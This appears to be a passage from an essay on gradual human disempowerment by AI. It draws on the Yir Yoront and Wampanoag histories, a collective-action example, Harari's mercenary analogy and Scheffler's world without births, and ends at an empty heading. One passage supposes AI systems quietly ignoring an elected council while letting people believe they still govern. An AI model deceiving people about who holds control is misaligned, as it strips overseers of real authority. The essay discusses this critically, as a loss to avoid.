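Taylor argues that Sharp mistook the myths for an inventory of the world. Sharp listed more than 220 totems for a single clan of about 40 people, including blood vessels, marriage and shame. If the other 25 clans had as many, there would have been some 5,000, with no place for European goods. But Taylor found only 65 totemic sites on the land of seven clans. He thinks totems stood for events in the myths that justified a clan's claim to its land, so a clan could keep its myths without explaining the steel axe. He also thinks the anxiety Sharp saw was about how to get European goods, a temporary problem that people solved by inviting missionaries to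 settle among them.

Taylor never collected a new list from the clan with 220 totems, so its members may have forgotten many of them. Most of the Yir Yoront had settled at another mission, Kowanyama, 65 kilometers to the south, so Taylor worked mainly with their neighbors, although Sharp had studied these peoples too and expected the same outcome for them. The neighbors still lived on the land their myths describe. A people that had accepted the same tools but lost its land might have kept far less of its religion.

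The surviving beliefs did not protect people from other harms. After his last visit, in 1988, Taylor described widespread alcohol abuse, rape, theft, neglect of children and old people, and fights that quite often ended in homicide. He wrote that tradition "clearly has no remedy" for these problems. People said they did not have the story for alcohol and did not know how to use it yet. One resident, a lay preacher, hoped the church could provide leadership, but only a handful of people still attended regularly.

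Taylor doesn't try to explain the violence or give figures for it, so we can't tell how much came from the changes of the previous fifty years. But people at Edward River suffered badly while their myths and rituals still made sense to them. Drinking and violence are therefore poor evidence that a people's way of life has lost its meaning, and a population displaced by AI could keep its culture and still be in serious trouble.

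### What people had agreed to

Gradual consent means more when people know what they are agreeing to. People could try a steel axe on a tree, but they couldn't test how their society would change once everyone had one. Inviting a mission was a larger, deliberate step. After an earlier outpost closed, they kept asking for a mission of their own because they wanted a fair and reliable supply of European goods. Taylor thinks they understood that they would have to change in return, but "had no idea what kind of cultural beings they were expected to become".

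For the first decade, residents worked alongside one missionary, J. W. Chapman. They built the houses and went back to hunting whenever the gardens and stores ran short. Later the mission brought in more staff, daily rations, small wages and a bell that marked the start of the working day, and residents came to depend on the staff almost completely. A cyclone flattened the village in 1964, and the state paid to rebuild it. Three years later a government department took over and set out to turn the settlement into an ordinary country town, which the people who had asked for a mission had not requested. Even so, residents looked back on the church's changes as improvements, and men were proud of what they had helped to build.

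Residents also had their own reason for leaving outsiders in charge. The authorities created posts for Aboriginal councillors and police, but residents would not accept one of their own having more authority over the others than kinship allowed. They did accept such authority from white staff. Taylor argues that by defending this limit on each other's authority, residents gave the staff a permanent place as managers.

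He quotes an example from the Pintupi, another Aboriginal people. A councillor who wanted to stop people from using a vehicle would ask the white boss to hold the keys. The councillor had obligations to his relatives and could not refuse their requests, but the boss could. People might hand decisions to AI for similar reasons, such as to avoid turning down a friend or disciplining a colleague. Handing over each decision might protect a relationship, but handing over many could leave people with little practice in governing themselves.

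Whether people can withdraw their consent depends on whether they can still live the old way. According to Métraux, peoples who exchange stone for steel quickly forget the old techniques, and many South American Indians even denied that anyone could fell a tree with a stone axe. A Yir Yoront man who wanted to go back to stone would also have needed trading partners who still dealt in it. The residents of Edward River could more easily have returned to hunting because they still knew the land and its plants and animals in great detail, although few wanted to live off it full time. Children born in the settlement had never agreed to move there, but they could still learn these skills from their elders. A company can similarly keep staff who know how to work without AI, but it has to pay them, and its competitors may not do the same.

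### Individual choices and a collective loss

People can also make well-informed choices and still end up worse off together. In an invented example, a village has 100 households, and each gains 2 units of well-being if it adopts a new tool. Each adoption also lowers every household's well-being by 0.05, including the adopter's, perhaps because it weakens a trading network that everyone uses. Whatever the others do, a household that adopts the tool is 1.95 units better off than if it had not.

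| Households that have adopted | Each adopter, compared with the start | Each household without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.95 | −0.05 |
| 20 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 40 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 70 | −1.50 | −3.50 |
| 99 | −2.95 | −4.95 |
| 100 | −3.00 | none left |

The early adopters do well, which makes the tool look like a good idea. Once more than 40 households have adopted it, even the adopters are worse off than before the tool arrived. But the last household still gains by adopting, because it moves from −4.95 to −3. Once all 100 have adopted, no household wants to give up the tool alone, because it would fall back to −4.95.

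Every household could know the whole table in advance and still adopt, so better information would not help. The households would have to decide together, for example by charging 2 units for each adoption and sharing out the money. They would also need to enforce the charge, since each would gain by evading it.

Whether households end up better off depends on the size of the shared loss. If each adoption took 0.01 from every household instead of 0.05, all of them would end up 1 unit better off. In South America, steel axes had both good and bad effects. The ethnographer Allan Holmberg gave axes to some of the Siriono of Bolivia, who could then gather about six times as many palm hearts in a day, and far more wild honey. They made the honey into mead and drank more often. According to Métraux, people without axes insulted and even beat those who had them, and the band broke apart. The Tupari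 of Brazil, by contrast, said that they got along better once every man could feed his family. But they got their axes by working for rubber companies, where they caught diseases that killed a large part of the tribe.

Competition makes it harder to agree on limits. Some peoples attacked neighbors who had steel tools, and the Conibo of the Upper Amazon threatened to kill a missionary if he kept giving tools to others. A village that turned down the new tools would have lived beside rivals who had them. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and states to face the same pressure with AI. A firm that replaces its workers keeps the savings, but harms such as lower tax revenue and weaker bargaining power for workers also fall on many other people.

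Network effects, in which a tool becomes more useful as more people adopt it, add to this pressure. In the village, adopting is always worth 1.95, but with a network effect it would be worth more each time another household joined. If hiring systems favor AI-written text, for example, each applicant who uses AI makes it harder for the others to get hired without it. They may all end up paying for AI help without improving their chances of getting a job.

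The example shows that choices that benefit each member of a community can still harm the community as a whole. Whether AI adoption works this way depends on harms that nobody has added up. Someone who uses AI to translate a letter probably does almost no harm to other people, while a government that replaces its soldiers with machines may greatly harm every citizen. Rules could limit the second kind of use without restricting the first.

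### Harari's mercenaries and immigrants

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to mercenaries. He told how Vortigern, king of the Britons, was losing a war against the Picts and Scots and hired Anglo-Saxons to fight for him (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it over. Harari thinks leaders understand this danger with human mercenaries but forget it with AI because they don't accept that AI systems can think for themselves.

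Harari called the story "part myth, part history". A legend can show how a helper with its own aims could turn on the person who invited it, but not how likely that is. Even if every detail were true, it would be a single case, and people have less reason to retell stories about mercenaries who took their pay and went home. The story also involves a rebellion, which gradual disempowerment does not require. The missionaries at Edward River never turned on their hosts, but the residents still became dependent on them.

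Harari also described AI systems as immigrants and said that millions of them will arrive at the speed of light, without visas. He said they will work as doctors and teachers but also take jobs, change every country's culture and probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China. He doubted that such fears are true of all human immigrants, but said they would definitely be true of AI. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because immigrants decide to move and can become loyal citizens, whereas companies decide where to offer their AI systems. A government that wants to control the arrival of AI has to regulate those companies.

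The comparison is more useful for thinking about who gives consent. A country decides collectively whom to admit, while people usually adopt AI one user or firm at a time. Harari asked leaders to decide whether AI systems should count as legal persons, able to own property and sue in court. He said countries should have decided ten years ago whether to let AI systems act as persons on social media, and warned that in another ten years it would be too late to decide about courts and financial markets. He gave no evidence for that date. But in the village, too, an agreement is easiest to reach before anyone has a tool to give up.

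### Does consent remove the wrong or the harm?

Consent can remove a wrong when the people who agree are free to refuse, know roughly what will follow and bear any harm themselves. A missionary who gave a woman an axe she wanted did not wrong her. The older men lost authority without agreeing to it, but that doesn't show anyone wronged them, since they had no obvious right to be the only people who owned axes.

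In the village, however, each household agrees only to its own adoption of the tool, not to the 99 others that harm it. A household that adopts the tool gains 1.95, while its neighbors lose 4.95 in total. The household may do little wrong if it has no better option, but a company that sells the tool to everyone, knowing the combined effect, has less of an excuse. The company could not answer the neighbors' complaint by pointing out that every customer agreed. People displaced by AI could make the same complaint, even if they had used AI every day.

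Consent alone does not reduce the harm, since all 100 households lose 3 whether or not they chose freely. It may help indirectly by letting people decide what to adopt and how. The residents of Edward River baptized nearly all their babies, partly because baptism resembled an old rite for introducing newcomers to a place, but they mostly stopped marrying in church. That freedom to choose may have helped preserve their beliefs, as staying on their own land probably did, but it did not prevent the drinking and violence.

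Nobody can consent on behalf of people who are not yet born. Parents can only leave their children the means to return to an earlier way of life, as the elders of Edward River did when they passed on their knowledge of the land. If they don't, later generations can recover what was lost only from records or from other people who kept it, as the Wampanoag of Massachusetts set out to do with their language.

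## The return of the Wampanoag language, and what an outside culture provides

Wampanoag, the language of the people the Pilgrims met in Massachusetts in 1620, had no fluent speakers for about 150 years, starting around the middle of the nineteenth century. Today a few people speak it well again, and some children hear it from birth. The Wampanoag revived it themselves, but they needed resources from other peoples, including a Bible that missionaries had printed, related languages that other Native peoples still spoke, and the methods of university linguists. If AI displaced every human society, no outside people could give such help.

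### How the language came back

In the early 1990s Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe on Cape Cod, had visions on three nights in a row. People spoke to her in a language she didn't know, which she later concluded was Wampanoag. In *Hearing the Unheard III*, The Cambridge Language Collective's interview with Baird and her colleague Tobias Vanderhoop, she said she told Helen Manning, an Aquinnah Wampanoag elder, about her idea of reviving the language. Manning suggested calling a meeting to see what everyone thought. In 1993 Baird and Manning founded the Wôpanâak Language Reclamation Project, which uses the Wampanoag spelling of the name.

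English missionaries had given the language an alphabet in the seventeenth century to convert its speakers. The Wampanoag Bible of 1663, the first complete Bible printed in North America, is usually named after the minister John Eliot. But the Wôpanâak Language Reclamation Project (2025) credits the translation to Job Nesuton, John Sassamon and other Wampanoag speakers, and much of the typesetting to James Printer, who was Nipmuc. The Wampanoag soon used the alphabet for their own letters, wills, land deeds and petitions to the colonial governments. According to the project's *Project History*, no other Native language on the continent has as large a body of written documents.

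These documents had no standard spelling, and nobody alive had heard the language. Baird, who had no training in linguistics, earned a master's degree at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and worked there with the linguist Kenneth Hale. They compared Wampanoag with its relatives in the Algonquian family, which has about 40 languages, including some that people never stopped speaking.

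Sounds in related languages tend to correspond regularly. For example, English words that begin with "f" often match Latin words that begin with "p", such as "father" and "pater" or "fish" and "piscis". Someone who knows the pattern can make a good guess at a sound that an old document leaves unclear. Baird and Hale used such comparisons to settle on a standard spelling. Baird also used the related languages to work out the grammar, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Bringing a Language Back from the Dead* (2025). The project's dictionary now has more than 10,000 words.

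Baird's daughter Mae, born in 2004, was the first person in more than a century to grow up with Wampanoag as a first language. She is now vice president of the project's board. At least 500 students have taken classes, some as salaried full-time apprentices, but Baird thinks only about nine people know the language well enough to help others learn it. The project wants its teachers to reach at least Intermediate High, a level well below a native speaker's.

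The project also opened a school in 2016. New America's *Native Language Reclamation Through Early Childhood Education* (2022) describes it as taking children aged 3 to 10 from four Wampanoag communities. The Mashpee Wampanoag Tribe has since taken over the school. It is no longer one of the project's immersion schools, but its pupils still learn the language and culture.

Leanne Hinton, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked on reviving other Native languages, told The Saturday Evening Post that she doubts everyone in these communities will ever speak their languages to one another again. She expects a few people in every generation to become specialists and keep the language available to the rest. That would be much more than the Wampanoag had in 1990, but it would fall well short of the project's goal of making the language a principal means of expression.

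Even so, the revival has clearly restored something that mattered to some people. Vanderhoop said that he can now pray and sing in the language, and that hearing babies babble in it is "sheer joy". Baird said that it gives people hope, but also described drug addiction as rampant in Native communities. Both have led the project, and neither gave figures on mental health. Their testimony is good evidence that some people have gained meaning, but it doesn't show that despair has fallen.

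### What outsiders gave and what they took

Outsiders helped keep the records. The Library of Congress has a copy of the Wampanoag Bible, and the town of Eastham displays an eighteenth-century copy of its original deed, written in Wampanoag. Records made by outsiders have helped other peoples too. *After decades of work, tribes overcome language revitalization barriers* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Julian Lang, a Karuk elder, deciphered field notes a linguist had made a century ago. Plenty Coups's words also survive because Linderman wrote them down. But many of the books printed in Wampanoag burned after King Philip's War, which colonists and Native peoples fought in 1675–76.

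Other societies also provided ideas, allies and an audience. The tribe calls its school "Wôpessori", a blend of Wampanoag and Montessori. Cultural Survival, an organization that supports Indigenous peoples, became involved in 2008, as it recounts in *Awakening a Sleeping Language on Cape Cod*. In 2010 Baird won a grant from the MacArthur Foundation, which helped pay for the work and made it better known. The Wampanoag have since become a model for others. The Mohegan of Connecticut, who had lost their own Algonquian language, made workbooks with Baird's help.

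A surrounding state can also give people a way to complain about what it has done to them. The Wampanoag petitioned the colonial governments in their own language, and Greenlandic women eventually won an apology and compensation from Denmark. According to *Expert to Revive Native Language* (2020), laws that recognize tribes have given them some ability to keep their communities together. In November 2026 three Wampanoag tribes signed a declaration on protecting their ancestral lands and working more closely together (Seonwoo, 2026, *Wampanoag Nation Council marks new chapter for three tribes*). They were acting for themselves, but within a legal system that outsiders had built.

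Individuals could also join the society around them. Baird grew up speaking English and earned a degree at one of that society's universities. Earlier generations had much less choice. According to Baird, settlers told Native people they would not hire or trade with them unless they spoke English and stopped acting "like an Indian". She said ministers taught that non-Christian Indians had no souls and that Christians had a duty to kill them.

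Most of the help therefore repaired damage that the helpers' own society had done. If the colonists had never come, the Wampanoag would not have needed an archive to learn their own language. Some of the help also came with traces of the old contempt. Vanderhoop recalled a well-meaning linguist who told people they were wrong, even about how to write the name of their own tribe.

The speakers of other Algonquian languages are an exception. They were colonized too, but some of them kept what the Wampanoag lost. Displacement by AI likewise might not reach every community at the same time or to the same degree. A town that still ran its own school, or a profession that still trained people to work without AI, could later teach others who had stopped.

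### What AI systems could replace

If displacement did reach everyone, AI systems could take over some of these functions but not all of them.

| What outsiders provided | If AI had displaced every human society |
|---|---|
| Records | AI systems could keep far more than any archive, including sound and film |
| Ideas to borrow | AI systems could invent many, but no other people would have tried living by them |
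| Allies and money | People would need help from AI systems or from whoever controlled them |
| An audience | People would still have one another, and perhaps AI systems that took an interest |
| Courts | Courts might survive, but AI systems might make or enforce their rulings |
| A society to join | People could live among AI systems, but not as members of another human society |

Records are the strongest reason for optimism. Baird had to work from a Bible and old legal papers, while someone who wanted to revive a lost human practice might be able to question an AI system trained on everything ever written about it. The system could correct mistakes, invent exercises and hold a conversation at any hour. Children already use machines for a similar purpose. *Meet the robots programmed by kids to speak their Indigenous languages* (Mills, 2026) describes Holden Hoy, a 12-year-old in Michigan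 who is building a robot to help him learn Anishinaabemowin, the endangered language of the Ojibwe.

Hoy has a mentor, a community and a reason to learn, and he uses the robot for something he wants to do. The Wampanoag documents also needed people like this. They lay in archives for generations, and the language came back only when members of several communities met and decided that they wanted it. People in relative disempowerment could still make that decision, but after human extinction nobody would be left to make it, however good the records were.

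Better records could also weaken the authority of living people over their own culture. The linguist who corrected the tribe's name knew more about Algonquian spelling than the people in the room did. The Wampanoag responded by training their own linguists, and Baird thinks this work succeeds best when people from the community do it. An AI system might know human history better than any person could, however much they studied. People might then let it decide what their traditions had been and how to continue them.

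### Is AI an heir of human culture?

AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so an AI successor to human culture would have absorbed much of it. English settlers did not grow up on Wampanoag stories, but the language models that might displace human writers have learned from those writers' books. Some people conclude that humanity would have an heir if AI displaced it, and would not really have lost its culture.

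People inherit culture as well as genes, and so far culture has depended on living human beings to carry it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called intelligent machines humanity's children, argued that this dependence would end once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture would then pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. He was not much alarmed that machines might replace humanity. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that people should give these children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute."

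Moravec hoped people would first enjoy a long retirement. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), taxes on robot companies pay for everyone's pension, and the retirement age gradually falls toward birth. Some communities live in "a comfortable imitation of an earlier period", while others try out new ways of life. Moravec relied on human voters to control the companies, but Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that votes would be enough.

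The economist Robin Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AI systems are literally our descendants. He counts as "genes" whatever parts of people shape their own and their descendants' behavior, and he argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. He says developers are now giving AI systems tendencies to express and value such things as laughter, friendship, art and law, and that these systems will tend to pass them on when they help build their successors. Because natural selection favors creatures that support their descendants, even very different ones, Hanson thinks it is a mistake to treat future AIs as rivals.

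In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says that people's cultural descendants are those they influence to behave as they do. The history of the Wampanoag is a good test of this definition. Vanderhoop said that English settlers used Wampanoag whaling practices to make money. English speakers borrowed "moose" and "moccasin" from Native languages of the region, and Massachusetts has a Wampanoag name. By Hanson's definition, then, the settlers were in a small way heirs of the people they displaced. That would have been little comfort to a Wampanoag family in 1900. The settlers also took what suited them and changed it. "Powwow" is related to a Wampanoag word meaning that someone is healing another person, but in English it came to mean a gathering.

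Hanson could rightly reply that the settlers inherited very little of the culture they displaced, while AI systems are inheriting nearly everything they can from human culture. But he also writes that the descendants most worth supporting are, among other things, those who do the least harm to other descendants. AI systems that pushed human children out of every role that mattered would do badly by that standard.

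Readers who replied to Hanson raised the more basic objection that even if AIs count as descendants, it doesn't follow that anyone should care about them as they care about human ones. People are attached to particular human beings, and to humanity because its members share a kind of experience, rather than to whatever carries their influence furthest.

Hanson suspects that prejudice leads people to fear future AIs more than future humans. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, people have this extra fear because they expect AIs to be more violent or to pursue worthless goals. Hanson thinks both expectations are false, so he attributes the fear to favoritism toward one's own group. But people can want their community to continue without thinking badly of anyone else. A Wampanoag mother can teach her daughter the language without believing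 that English is inferior or that its speakers are dangerous.

Wampanoag speakers are also free to change the language. It now has a standard spelling that its seventeenth-century writers never used, and the project's leaders say that a healthy language has to grow and change. The Wampanoag regained the ability to make such changes themselves and to use the language in their own prayers, songs and ceremonies. AI systems might one day adapt and use what they inherit from us in the same way. If they have experiences, they might even enjoy it, and that would be better than no human culture surviving. But they would be living their own lives, which would not give people back the roles they had lost.

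Wampanoag became a first language again because Baird had a child to raise in it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined a world in which nobody would ever have another child.

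## A loss shared by everyone, Scheffler's world without births

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, takes his world without births from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no birth has been recorded for more than twenty-five years. Humanity will end when the last person now alive dies, but everyone can expect a normal life span, and nobody has invaded their country or banned their customs.

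The Crow, the Greenlanders and the Wampanoag lost much of their way of life while most of humanity carried on. No such loss in history has affected everyone, so only imagined cases and smaller shared losses can suggest whether displacement by AI would be easier or harder to bear because everyone shared it.

### What depends on people not yet born

Scheffler, who does not believe in life after death, uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He argues that much of what people value depends on this.

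Scheffler begins with an asteroid that will destroy the earth thirty days after you die at the end of a normal life. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this, even though they would not live to see it. He also thinks few would weigh the end of joy and love against the end of torture and misery before deciding whether to mind. He concludes that people care about more than their own experiences and the best overall result, and that they also want the particular things they value to last. But the asteroid would kill everyone's surviving friends and children, and horror at those deaths could explain most of the reaction. In the infertile world, nobody's friends or children die early, so any remaining dismay must have another cause.

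Some activities would obviously lose their point. A researcher looking for a cure for cancer may not live to see one and expects most of the benefit to go to future patients. Many political campaigns and building projects also take a long time to produce results. Artists and scholars usually work for an audience, even if only an imagined one, and people who keep up a tradition or serve a nation want it to outlast them. Scheffler points out that people cheerfully work on such projects even though they expect to die before seeing the results, but the end of humanity would spoil the work for them.

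Scheffler is less certain about pleasures that seem to need no future. In James's novel, people lose interest even in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to revive it. The main character still tries to enjoy books, music and wine, but rarely succeeds. Scheffler suggests that people think of a good life as part of a chain of generations, so a novel or an excellent meal might mean something different if the chain were about to end. He expects "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair" in a world without births.

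Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will die before very long, yet people don't treat this as a catastrophe, as they do the end of births in the infertile world. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to people than their own survival or that of the people they love. One objection is that James's characters suffer only because they had expected humanity to continue. Scheffler doubts this, because he thinks people who grew up knowing that they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

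### The replies to Scheffler

The lectures became a book, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which includes replies by other philosophers. Two of them, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, denied that the infertile world reveals any limit to human selfishness. As Mark Johnston explains in Boston Review, people whose own lives would fall apart if humanity were ending have a selfish reason to want it to continue, though he adds that this reason may cover only the next few generations. Scheffler answered that the word "egoism" matters little. In a later chapter, *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2025), he argued that people have various reasons for caring about their successors, which can support moral reasons for doing so.

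Frankfurt also thought that people would go on caring about whatever they value for its own sake. Roman Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* quotes his example of an artist who finds it "enormously satisfying" to produce a marvelous painting, even if nobody will be left to admire it for long. Wolf had similar doubts. Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after his death. Frankfurt might still believe that philosophy was worth doing, but Altshuler asks whether he would bother to write any. He suspects that most people wouldn't, because they work partly to win the approval of good judges. But the island takes away living readers as well as future ones, while an artist in the infertile world would still have an audience for decades.

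Even if people did despair, they might be making a mistake. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman describes an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a single evening's exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody will photograph it. If Alice learns that humanity has become infertile, the same guests will still admire the sculpture in the same way, so Timmerman sees no good reason for her to value it less. He thinks most people choose jobs and hobbies that mainly affect people already alive, and that others could switch to such projects. But he assumes that society keeps working and that people go on treating one another decently, which Scheffler and James doubt.

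Johnston objects that Scheffler's view may imply that nobody has ever had a worthwhile life. Suppose a generation can live worthwhile lives only if a later generation does too. Humanity will end eventually, and the last generation will have no successors, so its lives will not be worthwhile. The same is then true of the generation before it, and so on back to the first human beings. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of investors depends on the next. He rejects the conclusion because eating, dancing, raising children and talking with friends bring a joy that does not depend on a later generation to confirm it.

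Antti Kauppinen has a good answer, described by John Danaher of NUI Galway in a review for IEET, a technology think tank. A cure for cancer that helps ten generations is valuable even if there is no eleventh. Later people can therefore add to the value of earlier lives without providing all of it, and humanity's end would affect lives less the earlier they were lived. On this view, the last generation would suffer a serious loss, but ours need not despair over an ending billions of years away.

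All these arguments rely on guesses about how people would feel. Peter Stone, reviewing *Death and the Afterlife*, points out that nobody has ever lived in such a world or anything like it, and sees no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about it, including his own. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, adds that the infertile world combines two losses, since the present generation dies and no other follows. We can't tell from people's horror at both together which matters more to them. He recommends that philosophers turn to social science. Scheffler's argument is therefore weak evidence that people would despair, but it shows how many ordinary activities depend on there being people later.

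Seana Shiffrin's reply, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, distinguishes between wanting particular things to survive, such as sonnets or a language, and wanting somebody to go on caring about things at all. The infertile world ends both, but the distinction bears directly on AI because other futures could preserve one without the other. An AI system might store every sonnet forever although nobody cared about poetry any more, or people's great-grandchildren might find sonnets dull and love something not yet invented.

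Most people would probably find the second future less sad, which suggests that valuing matters more to them than any particular thing they value. But few would take comfort in a future full of people who valued only cruelty, and Scheffler conceded in his response that matters might be different if people thought their successors would be thoroughly depraved.

### People who live on but no longer steer

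Peaceful displacement by AI would be much less final than infertility. People would still have children, and those children would still care about things. But humans would lose influence over how the world develops, and perhaps the sense that their contributions are needed.

| Activity | In a world without births | If people live on beside AI that runs society |
|---|---|---|
| Research that takes generations | Nobody is left to benefit | People benefit, but AI may do the research |
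| Art and scholarship | The audience dies out | The audience remains but may prefer AI's work |
| Keeping up a tradition | Nobody can take it over | Children can take it over if they want to |
| Serving a people or nation | The group dies out | The group survives with little say in its own future |
| Raising children | Impossible | Possible, but parents may not know what to prepare them for |
| Food, music, company | Perhaps less enjoyable | Still available |

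The contrast is clearest for a cancer researcher. In the infertile world, a cure would come too late to help anyone. In a world run by AI, patients might get the cure sooner than any human team could have found it. Curing cancer would matter as much as before, but the researcher's own work would no longer serve a purpose. A researcher who cared only about the patients should be delighted. If she also wanted to be the person who helped them, she would have lost something, though the loss seems small compared with the lives saved.

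How bad this would be depends on why humanity's future matters to people. Many readers take Scheffler to mean that people find meaning by contributing to that future. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argued that attachment to it matters instead. A grandmother can be attached to her grandchildren's future without helping to shape it. If Metz is right, people displaced by AI could keep much of the meaning they would lose in the infertile world. They could lose that meaning even while humanity flourished if it depends on contributing.

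Both probably matter, to degrees that vary from person to person. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman writes that about once a week he is "frozen by the prospect" that everyone will lose their job, perhaps quite soon. He wonders whether this dread points to a loss that nothing could repair. His is only one report, but it shows that a person can feel something like the dismay Scheffler describes without expecting humanity to end.

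Scheffler also thinks that people want to feel at home in a future they will not live to see. If friends and a familiar community will outlast them, the time after their deaths seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. AI could make the future feel strange while leaving it full of people. Parents today can roughly imagine their grandchildren studying, working and arguing about politics, but they would find it harder to picture a life in which machines made most of the important decisions.

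Scheffler discusses a case in which a powerful being offers people in the infertile world either a real human future or a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. He expects them to prefer the real future, because after taking the drug their activities would only seem to matter. The same reasoning applies if AI systems restored people's confidence by letting them falsely believe they were still in charge. An elected council whose decisions the systems quietly ignored would be a poor substitute for a real one, however satisfied its members felt. The same goes for a job that is useful only because it keeps the worker cheerful, if the worker doesn't know this.

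Johnston says that a human future without worthwhile lives would demoralize him at least as much as no future at all. His comic examples include Mafia-like families fighting on a galactic scale and humanity doing nothing but taking part in reality shows. They suggest that survival alone may not give people what Scheffler thinks they need. Whether a comfortable life without influence would be worthwhile is in dispute, but Johnston's own list of simple joys suggests that it could be, since people need no power over society to dance or raise children.

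Some people would find the future easier to accept if they regarded AI systems as successors. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that Scheffler's afterlife could consist of artificial beings instead of humans, if they perceived the world much as people do and shared enough of their values. They would be more likely to survive than our biological children because they would resist disease better. He thinks looking forward to such successors could give people's lives meaning now. In Shiffrin's terms, valuing would continue if these beings really cared about things, but not if they only produced what people used to value. Danaher's argument helps more with the fear of extinction than with the loss of influence, because people who live on beside capable artificial offspring may still have nothing to contribute.

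Altshuler thinks that people choose projects suited to a mortal life, such as work that others can take over. People who had never known a world that humans steered might likewise choose projects suited to their own world, and so miss nothing. But Greenland's history is a reason not to count on this, since suicide there rose most steeply among young people who had never held the old roles.

### Merit and counting coups

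The editors of The Point, a magazine of ideas, worry about a loss deeper than the loss of influence. They think most critics of AI focus too much on its material effects, such as lost jobs and the energy data centers use. They worry that AI could also make some of the concepts by which people judge their lives unintelligible, with merit as their main example. This happened to the Crow when counting coups no longer made sense.

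Merit helps people decide who deserves honor, money or attention. People disagree about who has it and how much it should count, but they can only argue about this because the word makes sense to all of them. The editors admit that modern societies have nothing like the single, coherent set of standards that the Crow had. They argue that such societies still share some concepts, and that merit is one way these societies recognize what people do with their freedom.

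AI threatens the concept of cheating, according to the editors, because companies offer to help with every task and make it easy to pass off a machine's work as one's own. Teachers now call this cheating, but children who grow up with constant offers of help may come to see writing an essay alone as a hobby, like using a typewriter. Cheating on an essay would then be impossible, as ordering is in Lear's world without restaurants, because nobody would expect students to write essays themselves. For the same reason, nobody could take an honest writer's pride in an essay.

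The editors see the same danger for authenticity, expertise and deliberation, which all suffer if people care only whether a piece of code, a military target or a love letter "works". A letter that an AI system wrote after studying a couple's messages might please its reader more than a clumsy one from the lover. The editors ask what would be left of romantic love if people could no longer explain why the lover should have written the letter. Parents would have a similar problem if they could no longer hold their children to the standards of effort they themselves grew up with.

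This is plausible for essays but less so for merit as a whole. Cars have been faster than runners for over a century, and people still admire a fast runner because everyone can see who ran the race. Merit is in more danger where people work in private and others see only the result, though teachers can ask students to write in class. The new insults that the editors mention, such as "slop" for careless machine-made content, also suggest that people still judge work by the old standards. Merit may therefore come to cover fewer activities and still make sense.

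The editors then say that the comparison with the Crow fails. An outsider could see the end of the old Crow life as the sacrifice of one way of life for progress, although the editors call this view disputable. Promoters of AI often defend it by citing such trade-offs in the past. But some technology founders look forward to merging people with machines, and for them, the editors write, "humanity itself is the primitive tribe". The sacrifice would then include intellect, imagination and practical reasoning, which people need to have any shared ethical concepts.

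That would be worse than what happened to Plenty Coups. He lost the standards he had lived by, but he could still imagine his people one day finding new ones. People who had lost the ability to imagine and reason for themselves could not do even that. The editors therefore doubt that his kind of hope would be enough in the worst case, and they want people to protect their concepts now rather than wait for something like them to return. They recommend discussing where AI belongs and creating places without it, such as college classrooms with strict rules or reading groups in the Catskill Mountains that ban digital technology.

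The essay's argument conflates how many people suffer a loss with how deep the loss is. AI could take over everyone's work and decisions and still leave people able to think, argue and invent new customs, or a single profession could lose its skill at reasoning while everyone else kept theirs. A universal loss would be most dangerous if it included these abilities, because nobody would be left to teach them again. The essay offers no measurements showing that using AI destroys them, and founders who talk about merging with machines may never achieve it. But the proposal for places without AI makes sense even if the danger is small, because a few communities that kept practicing these abilities would stop the loss from becoming universal.

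### Shared unemployment

A loss may hurt less when other people share it, because nobody has to feel like a failure. Universality may therefore have a benefit, though so far it has mostly looked like a disadvantage. Unemployment is a useful example because some unemployed people have many unemployed neighbors and others have hardly any.

Where nearly everyone works, people without a job may feel they are breaking an unwritten rule. If many of their neighbors are also out of work, the rule may weaken, and they might feel less shame and suffer less. But high unemployment also makes a new job harder to find, and worrying about that could cancel out the relief.

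Even if shame does fade in this way, sharing the loss would remove only the harm that comes from comparison. Suppose losing a job lowers someone's well-being by 10 points, 4 because the neighbors still work and 6 because the days are empty and nobody needs the person's help. If everyone lost their jobs, the 4 points of harm might disappear, but the other 6 would remain. The Rohingya trial suggests that the second kind of harm is real. Hardly anyone in the camps could legally work, so the refugees had little reason to be ashamed of having no job, yet those who got one felt clearly better. Some of them may have enjoyed being better off than their neighbors, so the trial doesn't show how large each kind of harm is.

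Ordinary unemployment leaves people some hope of finding another job. Those with many unemployed neighbors may feel less ashamed but still expect to work again. Displacement by AI could end both the shame and the hope. A society without jobs might in time develop other ways to earn respect, but people would compare themselves by these too, and some would do badly.

A shared loss might help people more in politics than in private life. A government may ignore a small group of displaced workers, but it can hardly overlook a whole population in the same position. This advantage would last only while governments still needed their people, so a population that lost its influence first might not get what it wanted even if everyone agreed.

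### Who would lose first

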